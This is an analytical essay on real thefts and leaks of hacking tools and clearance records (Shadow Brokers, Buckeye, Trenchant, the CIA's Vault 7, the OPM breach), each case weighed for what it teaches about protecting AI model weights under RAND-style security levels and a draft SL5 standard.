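On 13 August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced online that it had hacked the NSA-linked Equation Group. *Hackers Have Allegedly Stolen NSA-Linked 'Cyber Weapons' and Are Auctioning Them Off* (Hackett, 2016) reports that the group gave away some files as proof, including tools for attacking firewalls made by Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and the Chinese company Topsec. Experts who looked at the code thought it was genuine, and some names in it were consistent with NSA programmes in Snowden's documents. The newest files appeared to date from 2013.

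The Shadow Brokers offered the remaining files in an auction. Losing bidders would not get their money back, and the group would publish everything if the bids reached about half a billion dollars in bitcoin. Within a few days the auction had received about $24. Most observers concluded that it was a way to get attention.

The group kept releasing files for months. It published a bundle of tools on 14 April 2017, according to CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions. The bundle included EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, and a backdoor called DoublePulsar, according to *Buckeye*, a report by the US security company Symantec.

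Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue a month earlier, in March 2017, but the update protected only computers whose owners installed it. In May, criminals used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The NotPetya attack also used some of the leaked tools. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) put the damage from each attack at billions of dollars. Those rough estimates cover all the damage, so they don't show how much of it depended on the NSA's tools. Still, the attacks show that losing a capability can hurt many people with no connection to its owner.

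Microsoft's update also made every copy of the exploit less useful, including the thief's. Nobody can do the same to stolen model weights.

### Where the files came from

At first, many experts thought that the Shadow Brokers had found the tools on a staging server, a computer outside the agency from which NSA hackers launched attacks. The hackers have to load their tools onto such a machine before using them, so anyone who breaks into it can copy the tools. The first files fitted this explanation because they included scripts and working notes from attacks.

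The later releases did not fit the staging-server theory well. In *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?*, published on Schneier on Security in May 2017, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that these releases also contained PowerPoint presentations and operational notes, which nobody would have put on a staging server. He found it credible that the files came from more than one source, an idea he had first heard from the researcher Nicholas Weaver. On that view, the first files came from a staging server and the later ones from inside the NSA.

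An insider could have taken all of it. Schneier doubted that a foreign state was publishing files stolen by a spy it still had inside the NSA, because they contained enough detail for the agency to work out who could have taken them. A state that exposed its own spy would struggle to recruit another. He also doubted that the source was a whistleblower. Manning and Snowden had published quickly and had chosen documents about what the government was doing, while the Shadow Brokers published tools that were several years old. These arguments about motive are reasonable, but they don't rule out an insider who sold the files.

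A thief might also have taken the files from Martin's or Pho's home. Martin could not have published them himself, because he was in custody while the releases continued. But someone else could have obtained his hoard, with or without his help, and the dates were compatible with that. Schneier thought the documents pointed to someone with a different kind of access from Martin's, though he conceded that Martin was the simplest explanation.

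The essay also mentioned a second employee, probably Pho, from the NSA's hacking unit. The Washington Post had reported his arrest without naming him. An official told the newspaper that he was not thought to have shared the material with another country, but Schneier noted that this is not the same as knowing he hadn't. Kaspersky later reported a backdoor on what was probably Pho's computer, so the files may have been stolen without his knowledge. Neither man's criminal case settled the question.

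The remaining possibility is that someone broke into the NSA's internal network, which would explain why the releases contained both tools and internal presentations. Schneier's evidence for this was indirect. The NSA's own tools could break into other networks in this way, and an intrusion would explain why some people had called for the NSA's director to be fired in 2016. But Martin's thefts, which also came to light that year, could explain those calls just as well.

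Schneier guessed that Russia was behind the releases, because few countries were both able to hack the NSA and willing to publish what they found. He could think of only two, Russia and China, and China was trying to improve its relations with the United States at the time. This reasoning assumes that the theft was difficult. If the tools came from a home computer full of pirated software, many more people could have taken them.

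Two years later, Symantec still described the Shadow Brokers as "a mysterious group".

### What follows from a loss with an unknown route

Whichever account is right, someone outside the NSA had working copies of its tools by August 2016, so the agency must have had copies in at least one place where it could not protect them. If Weaver's theory is correct, there was more than one such place. This supports RAND's warning that model weights are only as secure as their least protected copy.

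It's much harder to say how long the NSA took to learn of the loss after it began (the time to detection). The newest files in the first release dated from 2013, but the thief could have copied them years later from an old archive. The NSA could also have discovered the theft well before the Shadow Brokers appeared. The three years between the newest files and their publication therefore don't measure the time to detection.

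The public evidence also does not show which defence failed. If the tools came from a staging server, the NSA's hackers were careless outside the agency's own buildings. If they came from Martin's house, the searches at the exits were inadequate. If someone broke into the internal network, its separation from the internet failed. An AI company would need a different remedy for each of these failures. Because the source of the tools is not publicly known, the case does not prove that isolated networks do not work or that staff cannot be trusted.

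### Losing a tool by using it

A state can also lose a tool without anyone stealing it from the agency. In 2019 Symantec reported that a hacking group it calls Buckeye had been using a version of DoublePulsar since at least March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published their version. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* noted that researchers had linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security. Buckeye first used the tool on 31 March 2016 against a target in Hong Kong and attacked an educational institution in Belgium an hour later.

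Buckeye's version differed from the one that later leaked. It appeared to work on newer versions of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, which the original developers may have added. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the Equation Group's program for managing its tools, which suggests that Buckeye had obtained only a few of those tools.

Because of these differences, Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it captured during an Equation Group attack. To use an exploit, an attacker has to send it to the target, and a target who is watching closely can record what arrives. Symantec thought the technical evidence gave less support to the possibility that Buckeye had got into a poorly secured Equation Group server or that someone in the group had leaked the tools.

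Symantec was more confident when it announced the research than in the report itself. Scoop's *Buckeye attack group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers leak* included Symantec's statement that this was the first case it had seen of attackers recovering unknown tools used against them and using them against others. The report's more cautious wording, that how Buckeye obtained the tools "remains unknown", fits the evidence better, and CERT-EU took the same view.

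In 2021 the security company Check Point reported a similar case, in which a Chinese group had cloned an Equation Group exploit.

Buckeye delivered DoublePulsar with its own exploit tool, which relied on two Windows flaws that were unknown to Microsoft in 2016. Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, but someone kept using the exploit tool and the backdoor until at least September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye had passed them to another group or had carried on under another identity.

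If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, better vetting and stronger security at the NSA would have made no difference. The agency could have kept the tool secret only by using it less or by choosing targets who were unlikely to notice. An AI company is in a better position if it runs the model on its own computers, because customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. The company would lose much of this advantage if it installed the model on a customer's hardware, because it would then depend on the customer's security as well as its own.

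### The executive who sold to a Russian broker

Peter Williams sold hacking tools. According to Lawfare, he had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, from around 2007 to the mid-2010s. He then joined one of the companies that became Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant develops zero-day exploits and sells them only to the US government and selected allies.

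The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* dates Williams's thefts to between April 2022 and August 2025. He used his access to Trenchant's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components, which he sold to the Russian broker Operation Zero. The broker advertises publicly for exploits and says it sells only to customers from non-NATO countries.

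Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), by the journalist Kim Zetter, gives further details from the court record. Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network not connected to the internet. Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, then moved it to his own computer and removed anything that would identify him or Trenchant. Manning had exploited essentially the same weakness when she copied files to discs more than a decade earlier.

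Williams approached the broker himself, under the name John Taylor, and signed a separate contract for each tool. The broker agreed to pay him more if the exploits kept working, and he agreed to provide technical support for $10,000 a month.

| Date of contract | Promised price |
|---|---|
| April 2022 (the first sale) | About $240,000 |
| December 2023 | $2 million |
| June 2025 | $500,000 |
| All contracts together | About $4 million |

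Prosecutors said he received $1.3 million. Zero Day later reported that he earned more than $2.25 million from his job over the same period, so a high salary did not stop him from selling.

In October 2024, about 30 months after the first sale, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had part of one of its products. It had just made Williams general manager, and it had him oversee the internal investigation. The investigators concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant fired one of Williams's subordinates, and prosecutors said Williams stood by while the man took the blame.

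Williams kept selling while the FBI investigated. In July 2025 agents asked him how someone might steal code from the network without setting off alarms, and he described the method he had been using. He confessed in August, when the FBI confronted him with the evidence, and pleaded guilty in October to two counts of theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors asked for nine years in prison, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*. On 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months, just over seven years.

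The cost to Trenchant is uncertain. The Department of Justice put it at $35 million, based on Williams's own estimate for just two of the tools. Zero Day reported that the court later ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to pay. His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products rather than classified ones, and that Williams had chosen those he thought least likely to cause harm.

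Trenchant resembles an AI company more closely than the NSA does. It was a private business whose main asset was code that a foreign state wanted, and it kept that code on an isolated network. There is no public sign that a Russian service recruited Williams, so in RAND's scheme he looks like an insider acting alone, and a company at SL3 should be able to stop such an insider. Trenchant's loss is therefore weak evidence about whether SL5 would work. The draft SL5 standard's two-person rule would have made his thefts harder, although a general manager can pressure the second person. A company also needs someone outside the chain of command to investigate a suspected theft, because otherwise the thief may receive the findings.

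The case also shows how cheaply a state might obtain a capability. In September 2023, Operation Zero publicly offered up to $20 million for tools to break into phones. A government that buys from such a broker does not have to find a disloyal employee, because one may approach the broker.

### After the sale

Williams had no control over the tools once he had sold them. He told the FBI that he had recognised code he wrote and sold to the Russian broker being used by a broker in South Korea, and that he had sold the Russians at least one more tool after that. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reported that when the US Treasury sanctioned the company in February 2026, it said Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* had already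 said that hackers had "likely" used the exploits against numerous victims, but did not name any.

A set of iPhone hacking tools called Coruna may be connected to the case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced its spread during 2025. In February, a surveillance company's customer was using it against selected targets. By the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had put it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. At the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China was using it on fake financial websites to attack vulnerable iPhones in any location and steal cryptocurrency.

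Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant developed at least part of Coruna, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) treats their account as definite proof of US origin and repeats speculation that the tools leaked through Williams. Two anonymous sources are not definite proof, and the public court documents do not identify the exploits Williams sold.

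Google called the tools' route from one user to the next "unclear", but thought their spread pointed to an active market in second-hand exploits. The surveillance company's customer could have lost or resold the tools, or another group could have captured them in use, as Buckeye may have done with DoublePulsar. Google obtained the complete set, with the developers' internal code names, partly because the criminals had carelessly put a test version online.

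## An approved network without monitoring: the CIA's Vault 7 loss

No public account explains how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's hacking tools. Much more is public about the theft of the CIA's hacking tools in April 2016. Prosecutors described the theft in court, and in 2017 a CIA task force investigated what had gone wrong. Part of its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) became public because the Justice Department used it as evidence.

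The tools belonged to the Center for Cyber Intelligence (CCI), the part of the CIA that hacks into computers to spy on foreign governments and terrorist groups. Its developers wrote them on a development network called DevLAN, which was separate from the agency's main computer system. Courthouse News described the servers as offline. The developers kept source code in a repository called Stash, shared documents on a site called Confluence, and put the final versions of their tools in a folder named "Gold".

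The CIA had certified and accredited DevLAN. Certification is a technical check of a system against a list of security requirements. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the remaining risk and let the system operate. A system can pass every check and still be easy to steal from if the list leaves out something important. The requirements for DevLAN left out user activity monitoring.

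### Joshua Schulte's theft

Joshua Schulte worked for CCI as a software developer from 2012 to 2016. For a time he was also one of the administrators of a server and of the programs that developers used to build their tools. *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes what he did, based on court documents and trial evidence.

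In March 2016 the CIA moved Schulte to another branch of CCI because of his disputes with another developer. The move took him off one of his projects. In April he used his administrator powers to regain control of it, and the CIA noticed. CCI's leaders ordered an immediate transfer of administrator privileges from the developers to another division. Schulte also received a warning.

Removing Schulte's privileges was a sensible response to a clear warning sign, and it came within weeks of his transfer. But removing privileges does not necessarily close sessions that are already open, and an administrator session he had secretly opened beforehand on one of the servers was still running.

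On 20 April, after the other developers had left, Schulte used the open session to restore his privileges and break into the backups. He copied what prosecutors call the entire archives of CCI's tool development. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files that recorded activity on the system. He sent the stolen files to WikiLeaks from his home computer, and by 5 May he had wiped its hard drives.

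WikiLeaks started publishing the material on 7 March 2017 under the name "Vault 7", and had made 26 releases by November. The CIA therefore took about ten and a half months to detect the loss, and found out only because WikiLeaks announced what it had. Schulte had left the agency by the time the CIA found out.

The U.S. Attorney's Office said the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and damaged its ability to collect foreign intelligence. At trial, a former CIA deputy director called it a "digital Pearl Harbor." *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools Due to Its Own Lousy Security* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a Washington Post report that the agency shut down some intelligence operations. Outsiders cannot check these claims, and most of them come from people who were seeking a long sentence for the leaker. Prosecutors asked for life in prison (Fortune, 2024).

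According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a jury found Schulte guilty of contempt of court and making false statements in March 2020, but could not agree on the espionage and hacking charges. A second jury convicted him on those charges in July 2022. A judge later threw out an obstruction charge and upheld the other convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). His 40-year sentence, imposed in February 2024, also covered child sexual abuse images the FBI had found on his computer.

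Schulte represented himself at the second trial. He argued that "hundreds of people had access" to the data and could have stolen it, according to TRT World's *Ex-staffer convicted in 'biggest theft' of secret info in CIA history*. He also told the jurors that prosecutors had no hard forensic proof against him, Courthouse News reported. The jury didn't believe him, but the CIA's weak security had made his argument easier to make. With a complete record of who had copied what, prosecutors could have answered it directly. The agency would have had to keep that record where its administrators could not reach it, because Schulte had been an administrator and had deleted logs.

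### What the CIA could not measure

The CIA's task force estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, or 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages of text. It could not narrow the range because DevLAN had no user activity monitoring or other safeguards that the agency used on its main system. Without knowing what was taken, an organisation can't tell which tools or operations it has to give up.

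Monitoring was only one of the things missing. The task force called day-to-day security at CCI "woefully lax" and listed several other weaknesses:

- users shared administrator-level passwords;
- there were no effective controls on removable media;
- most of the sensitive cyber weapons were not compartmented;
- historical data remained available to users indefinitely;
- the servers had no robust audit capability, meaning a reliable way to reconstruct what had happened on them.

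Some of these weaknesses make others worse. When several people share a password, a log can record the use of an administrator's account but not who used it, so better logs alone would not have been enough. If old data stays available to everyone, one theft can expose years of work as well as current projects.

The task force wrote that the CIA had moved too slowly to introduce safeguards it knew were necessary after breaches at other agencies, including those by Manning and Snowden. It blamed "resource choices and cultural resistance" for the delay in extending monitoring to systems outside the main network. CCI was also under pressure to meet growing demand for its tools, and had put building them ahead of protecting its own systems.

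The CIA's task force wrote that if someone had stolen the data for a foreign state and not published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, the computer systems that individual parts of the CIA ran for their own work.

In an internal report to its director, an agency has little reason to overstate its inability to detect theft, so this admission is credible. The CIA could not have ruled out that a foreign state had stolen from DevLAN, though the admission doesn't show that one had. A state that wants to use stolen tools has good reason to keep the theft quiet. Likewise, a government that stole model weights would gain more from running the model in secret than from publishing the files.

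### How an insecure network met every requirement

The CIA's task force accepted CCI's claim that DevLAN met every agency requirement at the time of the theft. It also thought blaming CCI's current managers would be unfair, since most of them had arrived later.

The rules were weak partly because of how the CIA divided responsibility for its computers. A central office looked after the main system, which the agency had been early to secure. Mission systems such as DevLAN developed outside that office's control because the people who ran them wanted particular functions quickly. The task force called this "shadow IT" and accepted that it often met a real need. But the agency had let the owners of these systems decide "how or if they will police themselves". No single officer had the power to make sure every system was secure and stayed that way, so nobody was accountable when one was insecure.

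The CIA's monitoring of people had the same gap. The agency gave regular security reviews and training to privileged users on its main system, but did not include privileged users on mission systems or developers with extraordinary access in this programme. Schulte had administrator privileges over the software that CCI used to build its hacking tools, so he was the kind of person the programme should have covered.

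The CIA's requirements also seem to have lagged behind national policy. Congress had set a deadline of October 2014 for putting the national insider-threat policy into effect. Eighteen months later, a network that held hacking tools could still meet every agency requirement without any monitoring of its users.

At the NSA, auditors found unfinished measures that the agency had reported as complete. The same kind of inspection at DevLAN might have found everything in order. Inspectors would have had to ask how a dishonest developer could get the code out of the building, whether or not a rule covered the method, to find the problem. An AI company therefore needs people who test its security by trying to steal its weights, as well as people who check its compliance.

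Congress had exempted intelligence agencies from a law that makes federal agencies follow cybersecurity standards from the Department of Homeland Security. In June 2020, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the exemption a mistake, according to Roll Call's *CIA suffered historic data loss from lax cybersecurity, report says*. He complained that the intelligence agencies still did not require a second proof of identity on their websites and had not adopted technology against phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up their passwords.

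Outside rules have a clear advantage because the office that wants to move fast does not write them. But the measures Wyden named mainly stop outsiders from logging in with someone else's password, and would have done little to stop a developer with a valid account on an offline network.

The draft SL5 standard requires monitoring, so a company that followed it would avoid DevLAN's most obvious mistake. The company could still, like the CIA, leave a system outside the rules, such as a cluster that a research team in a hurry runs for itself.

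### The folder that WikiLeaks probably did not get

The CIA's task force also found signs that one part of DevLAN, the Gold folder, had been harder to steal from. This folder held the final versions of all the tools and their source code. The task force assessed that WikiLeaks had everything from Stash and Confluence, but judged with moderate confidence that it did not have the Gold folder. WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its archive.

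The task force gave three reasons for its judgement. The Gold folder was better protected than the other data. It was also several terabytes, which made it harder to export (the weights of the largest models are about as big). Finally, WikiLeaks had released material from Stash even though the Gold folder contained newer versions of the tools that were easier to use. If WikiLeaks had obtained both, it would probably have released the newer versions.

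The last reason is the weakest, because it depends on guessing what WikiLeaks wanted. By October 2017 WikiLeaks had published mostly user and training guides and a limited amount of source code, and it may have been holding back finished tools on purpose. The task force could not settle the question from the logs, and admitted that it was making "educated assumptions" about the scope and timing of the loss. Its upper estimate of 34 terabytes is large enough to include a folder of several terabytes.

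Prosecutors' later description of the theft is hard to compare with the task force's. The U.S. Attorney's Office wrote in 2024 that Schulte had copied the "entire" tool development archives, which seems to include the Gold folder. The two accounts are compatible if the archives were the backups of Stash and Confluence and the finished tools were stored separately. Schulte may also have copied more than he sent to WikiLeaks. The prosecutors could draw on six more years of investigation, but they were summarising a crime for the public and did not mention the Gold folder by name.

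If the task force was right, the Gold folder is important evidence that a determined insider can't always take everything. Schulte was a skilled programmer with administrator privileges on a badly run network, yet WikiLeaks apparently did not get the most valuable files on it. The CIA did not have to fix the whole network to protect those files. The weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard follow a similar approach.

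This is stronger evidence that the folder's better protection worked if Schulte tried to take it, but there is no public evidence that he tried and failed. He may have had enough material without it, or too little time, in which case the protection may have made no difference. He was also one man working after hours, whereas a state could give a recruited employee years to copy the same files a little at a time.

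Protecting the finished tools also did not protect the knowledge needed to make them. Someone with the source code in Stash could rebuild a tool or write a similar one with little more than a programmer's time. The CIA's task force recommended stricter protection for zero-day exploits and other hacking tools. It wanted the agency to separate the tools, the people who worked on them and the knowledge of how the tools worked, and to give each person access only to what they needed.

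An AI company is better off in this respect, because a thief who gets the code for training a model still has to pay for the training. But its backups are a greater risk. Developers save copies of a model during training, and a late copy may work nearly as well as the finished version. Schulte took what he wanted from backups, and a thief could do the same at a company that guarded only the final weights.

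### How close CCI was to an AI laboratory

CCI is probably the closest match to an AI company in how its people worked, though it was not a private business like Trenchant. Its staff were software developers working in a hurry, who shared code in a common repository, wrote up their methods on an internal site and ran some of their own servers. The software they built would work for anyone who had a copy.

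The CIA's task force traced the weaknesses to a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". An AI laboratory has the same reasons to value creativity and collaboration, and it also has competitors who may release a better model first. Each security measure takes some of its researchers' time every day, while a theft may never happen or may go unnoticed, so even sensible people could keep putting the measures off.

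CCI also had warning signs that no one put together. The task force found that gaps in communication between line managers and the offices responsible for medical services, human resources, security and counterintelligence had sometimes prevented the agency from recognising an insider threat. Managers at the CIA knew about Schulte's dispute with a colleague and his misuse of privileges, unlike in Teixeira's unit, where people had kept their concerns to themselves. The managers dealt with the privileges but did not prevent the theft. An AI company that moves a difficult engineer to another team could easily treat the move as a personnel matter and never tell its security staff.

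The comparison is weaker in two other ways, both of which suggest that an AI company has the harder job. CCI's developers had security clearances and worked on an offline network, so outsiders would have found their code much harder to reach than code at a company whose researchers use internet-connected machines. CCI could also leave a finished tool in a folder until it was needed for an operation, whereas an AI company has to load its weights onto many machines to serve customers and run experiments. This makes the weights harder to lock away as the CIA did with the Gold folder.

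DevLAN, however, lacked most of the measures that the draft SL5 standard would use against an insider. Schulte also seems to have acted out of anger at the CIA, and there is no sign that a foreign state was directing him. His success, like Williams's, is therefore weak evidence about whether SL5 would withstand an attack by a state.

The Vault 7 loss is stronger evidence that expertise does not guarantee good security. Schulte and his colleagues built tools for what the CIA called human-enabled operations, in which a person with access to the target's network helps the agency get in. They knew better than almost anyone what an insider could do to a computer network, yet their own network had no effective defence against one. An AI company could hire excellent security staff and end up in the same position if each research team could decide whether monitoring was worth the delay.

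## Sensitive records outside the classified perimeter: the OPM breach

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's personnel office, not an intelligence agency, and the systems that intruders stole data from in 2014 and 2015 were unclassified. The breach is therefore poor evidence of how well an agency can guard a classified network. It is still relevant here because OPM managed background investigations for security clearances, and its databases held intimate details about people trusted with the government's secrets.

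Records like these are dependent data, meaning they help an attacker reach the people who guard a secret but don't contain the secret itself. They are also hard to isolate. OPM's systems had to accept outside connections because clearance applicants filled in their forms online and private firms carried out investigations.

### Two intruders, one of them unnoticed

The earliest intrusion investigators found dates from July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). They know of it only from malware discovered in 2015. OPM had kept poor records of activity on its network, and a committee staff member told Nextgov that the government will probably never know what data the intruders touched over about 17 months (*Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012*, 2016).

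On 20 March 2014 the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team warned OPM that data was leaving its network. The committee's full report, quoted in Krebs on Security (2016), calls the intruder Hacker X1. OPM chose to watch X1 for a while to learn what he was after, and during that time he copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held the background investigations. A witness told the committee that the documents would help an attacker find his way around those systems, and that some might contain account names or the network addresses of important machines.

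Watching an intruder can be sensible, because throwing him out before finding all his ways in warns him and may let him return. But OPM was watching only one intruder when another, whom the committee calls Hacker X2, logged in on 7 May with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations. X2 installed malware and created a backdoor.

Later that month OPM saw X1 install keyloggers on several database administrators' computers. On 27 May it expelled X1 in an operation it called "the Big Bang", without knowing about X2's backdoor. In *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), the House Oversight Committee judged that the breaches were likely connected and possibly coordinated. If so, X2 may have used the manuals X1 had taken, though the committee could not establish exactly how the attackers got in.

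By June, X2 had reached servers that supported background investigations. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) gives investigators' dates for most of what followed.

| When the data left | What the intruders took | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Around March 2014 | Manuals and documents about OPM's systems | Full extent unknown |
| From 3 July to August 2014 | Background investigation files | 21.5 million |
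| 15 December 2014 | Personnel records, from an Interior Department data centre | 4.2 million |
| About 26 March 2015 | Fingerprints | 5.6 million |

In July 2014, in response to press reports, OPM acknowledged the theft it had learned of in March and said that no personal information had left its network. X2 was copying the background files that same month.

OPM noticed X2 on 15 April 2015, when a contractor on its security team spotted suspicious traffic to opmsecurity.org, a domain registered under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's real name. That was just over 11 months after X2's login in May 2014. The committee also found traces from December 2013 of activity linked to the same theft, so detection may have taken longer.

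The totals in the table overlap. OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* divides the 21.5 million into 19.7 million people who had applied for a background investigation and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses or partners. All but about 600,000 of the people in the personnel records were also among the 21.5 million. The fingerprints belonged to a subset of the 21.5 million. OPM first put that subset at 1.1 million people, then raised the figure in September 2015 after finding archived records that nobody had analysed (*Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* (2015)).

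### Seven years of warnings

OPM's inspector general had reported weak security management in every annual audit since 2007. Michael Esser, who ran the audits, told Congress that individual offices had managed their own computer systems, often through staff who had no security background and another full-time job (*Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015)). The CIA had similarly left DevLAN's security to the network's owners.

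The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (12 November 2014) found that OPM had no complete list of its servers and databases. Eleven of its 47 major systems were running without a valid authorisation, the formal security assessment that every federal system needs. Two of the eleven belonged to the office responsible for background investigations. The auditors recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but OPM shut down none of them. The following year, the auditors found up to 23 major systems without a valid authorisation.

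OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, defended her decision not to shut the systems down at a hearing in June 2015, which the committee published as *OPM* (2016). She said she had to consider all the work the systems did, and that the intruders were already inside when the recommendation arrived. She was right that a shutdown in November would have come too late to protect the background files. It might have protected the fingerprints, which the intruders took four months later.

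A missing authorisation does not prove that a system was insecure, and DevLAN was unsafe despite its accreditation. Esser told the committee he did not know whether any of the weaknesses he had reported led to the breach.

According to Nextgov, the committee found that 99 percent of users needed only a password to get onto OPM's networks. By Esser's figures, however, more than 95 percent of OPM's workstations required an identity card by the end of September 2014. The two counts may refer to different dates, and requiring a card at office workstations does not stop someone from logging in from elsewhere. None of the 47 major applications required the card, and OPM did not require a second proof of identity for remote logins until early 2015.

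The committee concluded that this second check would have cut off the intruder's access. It would probably have stopped X2 from logging in with only a contractor's password. But after logging in, X2 installed a backdoor, and an intruder with a working backdoor may not need to log in again, so OPM needed the check in place before May 2014.

In 2012, OPM's technology office disputed the inspector general's rating, arguing in part that the agency had lost no sensitive data that year. The inspector general replied that it had lost some. The intruders' first known access, in July 2012, fell in the same fiscal year.

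OPM's defences were nothing like those SL5 requires. The agency spent about $7 million a year on cybersecurity in fiscal years 2013 to 2015, according to the House Oversight Committee, while the government as a whole spent $13.1 billion in fiscal year 2015. The breach was a remote intrusion, probably by a state, but the intruders did not need the resources of a top-priority operation to get in.

### What a foreign service can do with a clearance form

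On an SF-86, applicants list where they have lived, studied and worked, name their immediate family and people they know, and answer questions about their health, finances and any criminal record. ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study*, which US counterintelligence officials use for training, mentions treatment for mental health problems, illegal drugs, alcohol abuse and debt. Some of the stolen files also contained what investigators had learned from interviews.

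A recruiter could use these records to decide whom to approach and how. Someone in serious debt may be open to an offer of money, and the friends and relatives listed could make an introduction. Blackmail is a less obvious use, because an applicant who admitted past drug use on the form has already told the government, so a threat to inform his employer has little force. But he may still fear his family finding out, and the interview notes may include things he never disclosed.

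The files could also help identify intelligence officers who were not in them. The CIA did its own background checks, so its staff were not in OPM's investigation records. A CIA officer posing as a State Department employee at an embassy would therefore be missing from the files, though the real diplomats would be there. Anyone with the stolen data and the embassy's staff list could look for names that appeared only on the list.

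### Reported harm and feared harm

The clearest operational consequence was the withdrawal of CIA officers from the US embassy in Beijing, which The Washington Post reported in September 2015. HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records* attributes this to current and former officials, who called the move a precaution. According to VOA, the officials spoke anonymously and the number of officers is unknown. The CIA declined to comment. CNN (2015) reported that intelligence officials thought staff of the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency in China were at risk of exposure.

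If these reports are right, the CIA lost the officers' work in Beijing even though nobody has shown that China had identified any of them. The NSA had a similar loss when it abandoned initiatives after Pho removed files. The government also had to pay for identity protection for victims of the OPM breach, starting with a $20 million contract for the 4.2 million people in the personnel records.

Claims that China used the data are harder to assess. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* cites three former officials who said Chinese intelligence was rapidly identifying undercover CIA staff as they arrived in other countries, in some cases as soon as they cleared passport control. But these identifications began around 2013, and the background files were not stolen from OPM until July 2014.

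A passage in Schneier on Security's *How China Uses Stolen US Personnel Data* has the same problem. It describes Chinese and Russian operatives approaching the spouses of US officials whose sensitive work should have been hard to discover. It presents these approaches as coming after the OPM breach, yet dates the first puzzling cases to 2012. The 2014 theft therefore can't have caused the earliest cases, though it could have caused later ones. The intruders may have taken something useful during the months for which OPM has no records. China may also have used other stolen data or ordinary surveillance.

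Even China's responsibility for the breach is less settled in public than these accounts suggest. Officials privately blamed the Chinese government. The committee linked the breach to two hacker groups that security companies have tied to China, but its chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said only that the attack came from overseas.

Other harms are feared but not known to have happened. Krebs on Security relayed a question from someone in the intelligence community about whether the intruders could have changed records as well as copied them, granting clearances to people who already worked for them. There is no public evidence that they did. According to Schumach's statement, federal experts saw limited ways to misuse the fingerprints in 2015 but thought this could change as technology developed.

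An article for the Council on Foreign Relations was more sceptical about the danger to CIA officers. It argued that the agency was good at its job, and that the government could limit the damage because it knew what the thieves had taken. The second point is fair for the background files, but weaker for anything the thieves took before OPM kept proper records.

The stolen files are also hard to make useless because, unlike a password, facts such as where a person grew up or whom he married cannot be changed. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the data would remain valuable to China "until the people represented by the information age off". Stolen model weights may lose much of their value sooner, when better models appear.

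### The file that vetting creates

An attacker who cannot get into a weight enclave can look for someone who is allowed in. Adopting the draft SL5 standard would make this search easier in one respect, because the standard's "Private SF-86" would collect the same kind of information that OPM lost. However much such vetting can achieve, the file it creates needs protection from the first day. The draft also sorts staff into tiers, so a thief who stole the records on the top tier would learn the debts and family troubles of the people closest to the weights without having to identify those people by elimination.

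The company could keep this file off its ordinary personnel system, on a network as isolated as the one that holds its research. It could also record the decision about each person and delete most of the answers, so that a thief would find less. But that would make it harder to recheck employees, because investigators want to compare new answers with old ones. The NSA let Snowden start work there as a contractor without having seen an older record, the CIA's entry about him. The company would lose much less by deleting the files of people who have left or whom it never hired. OPM's databases went back so far that it considered anyone it had investigated since 2000 highly likely to be a victim.

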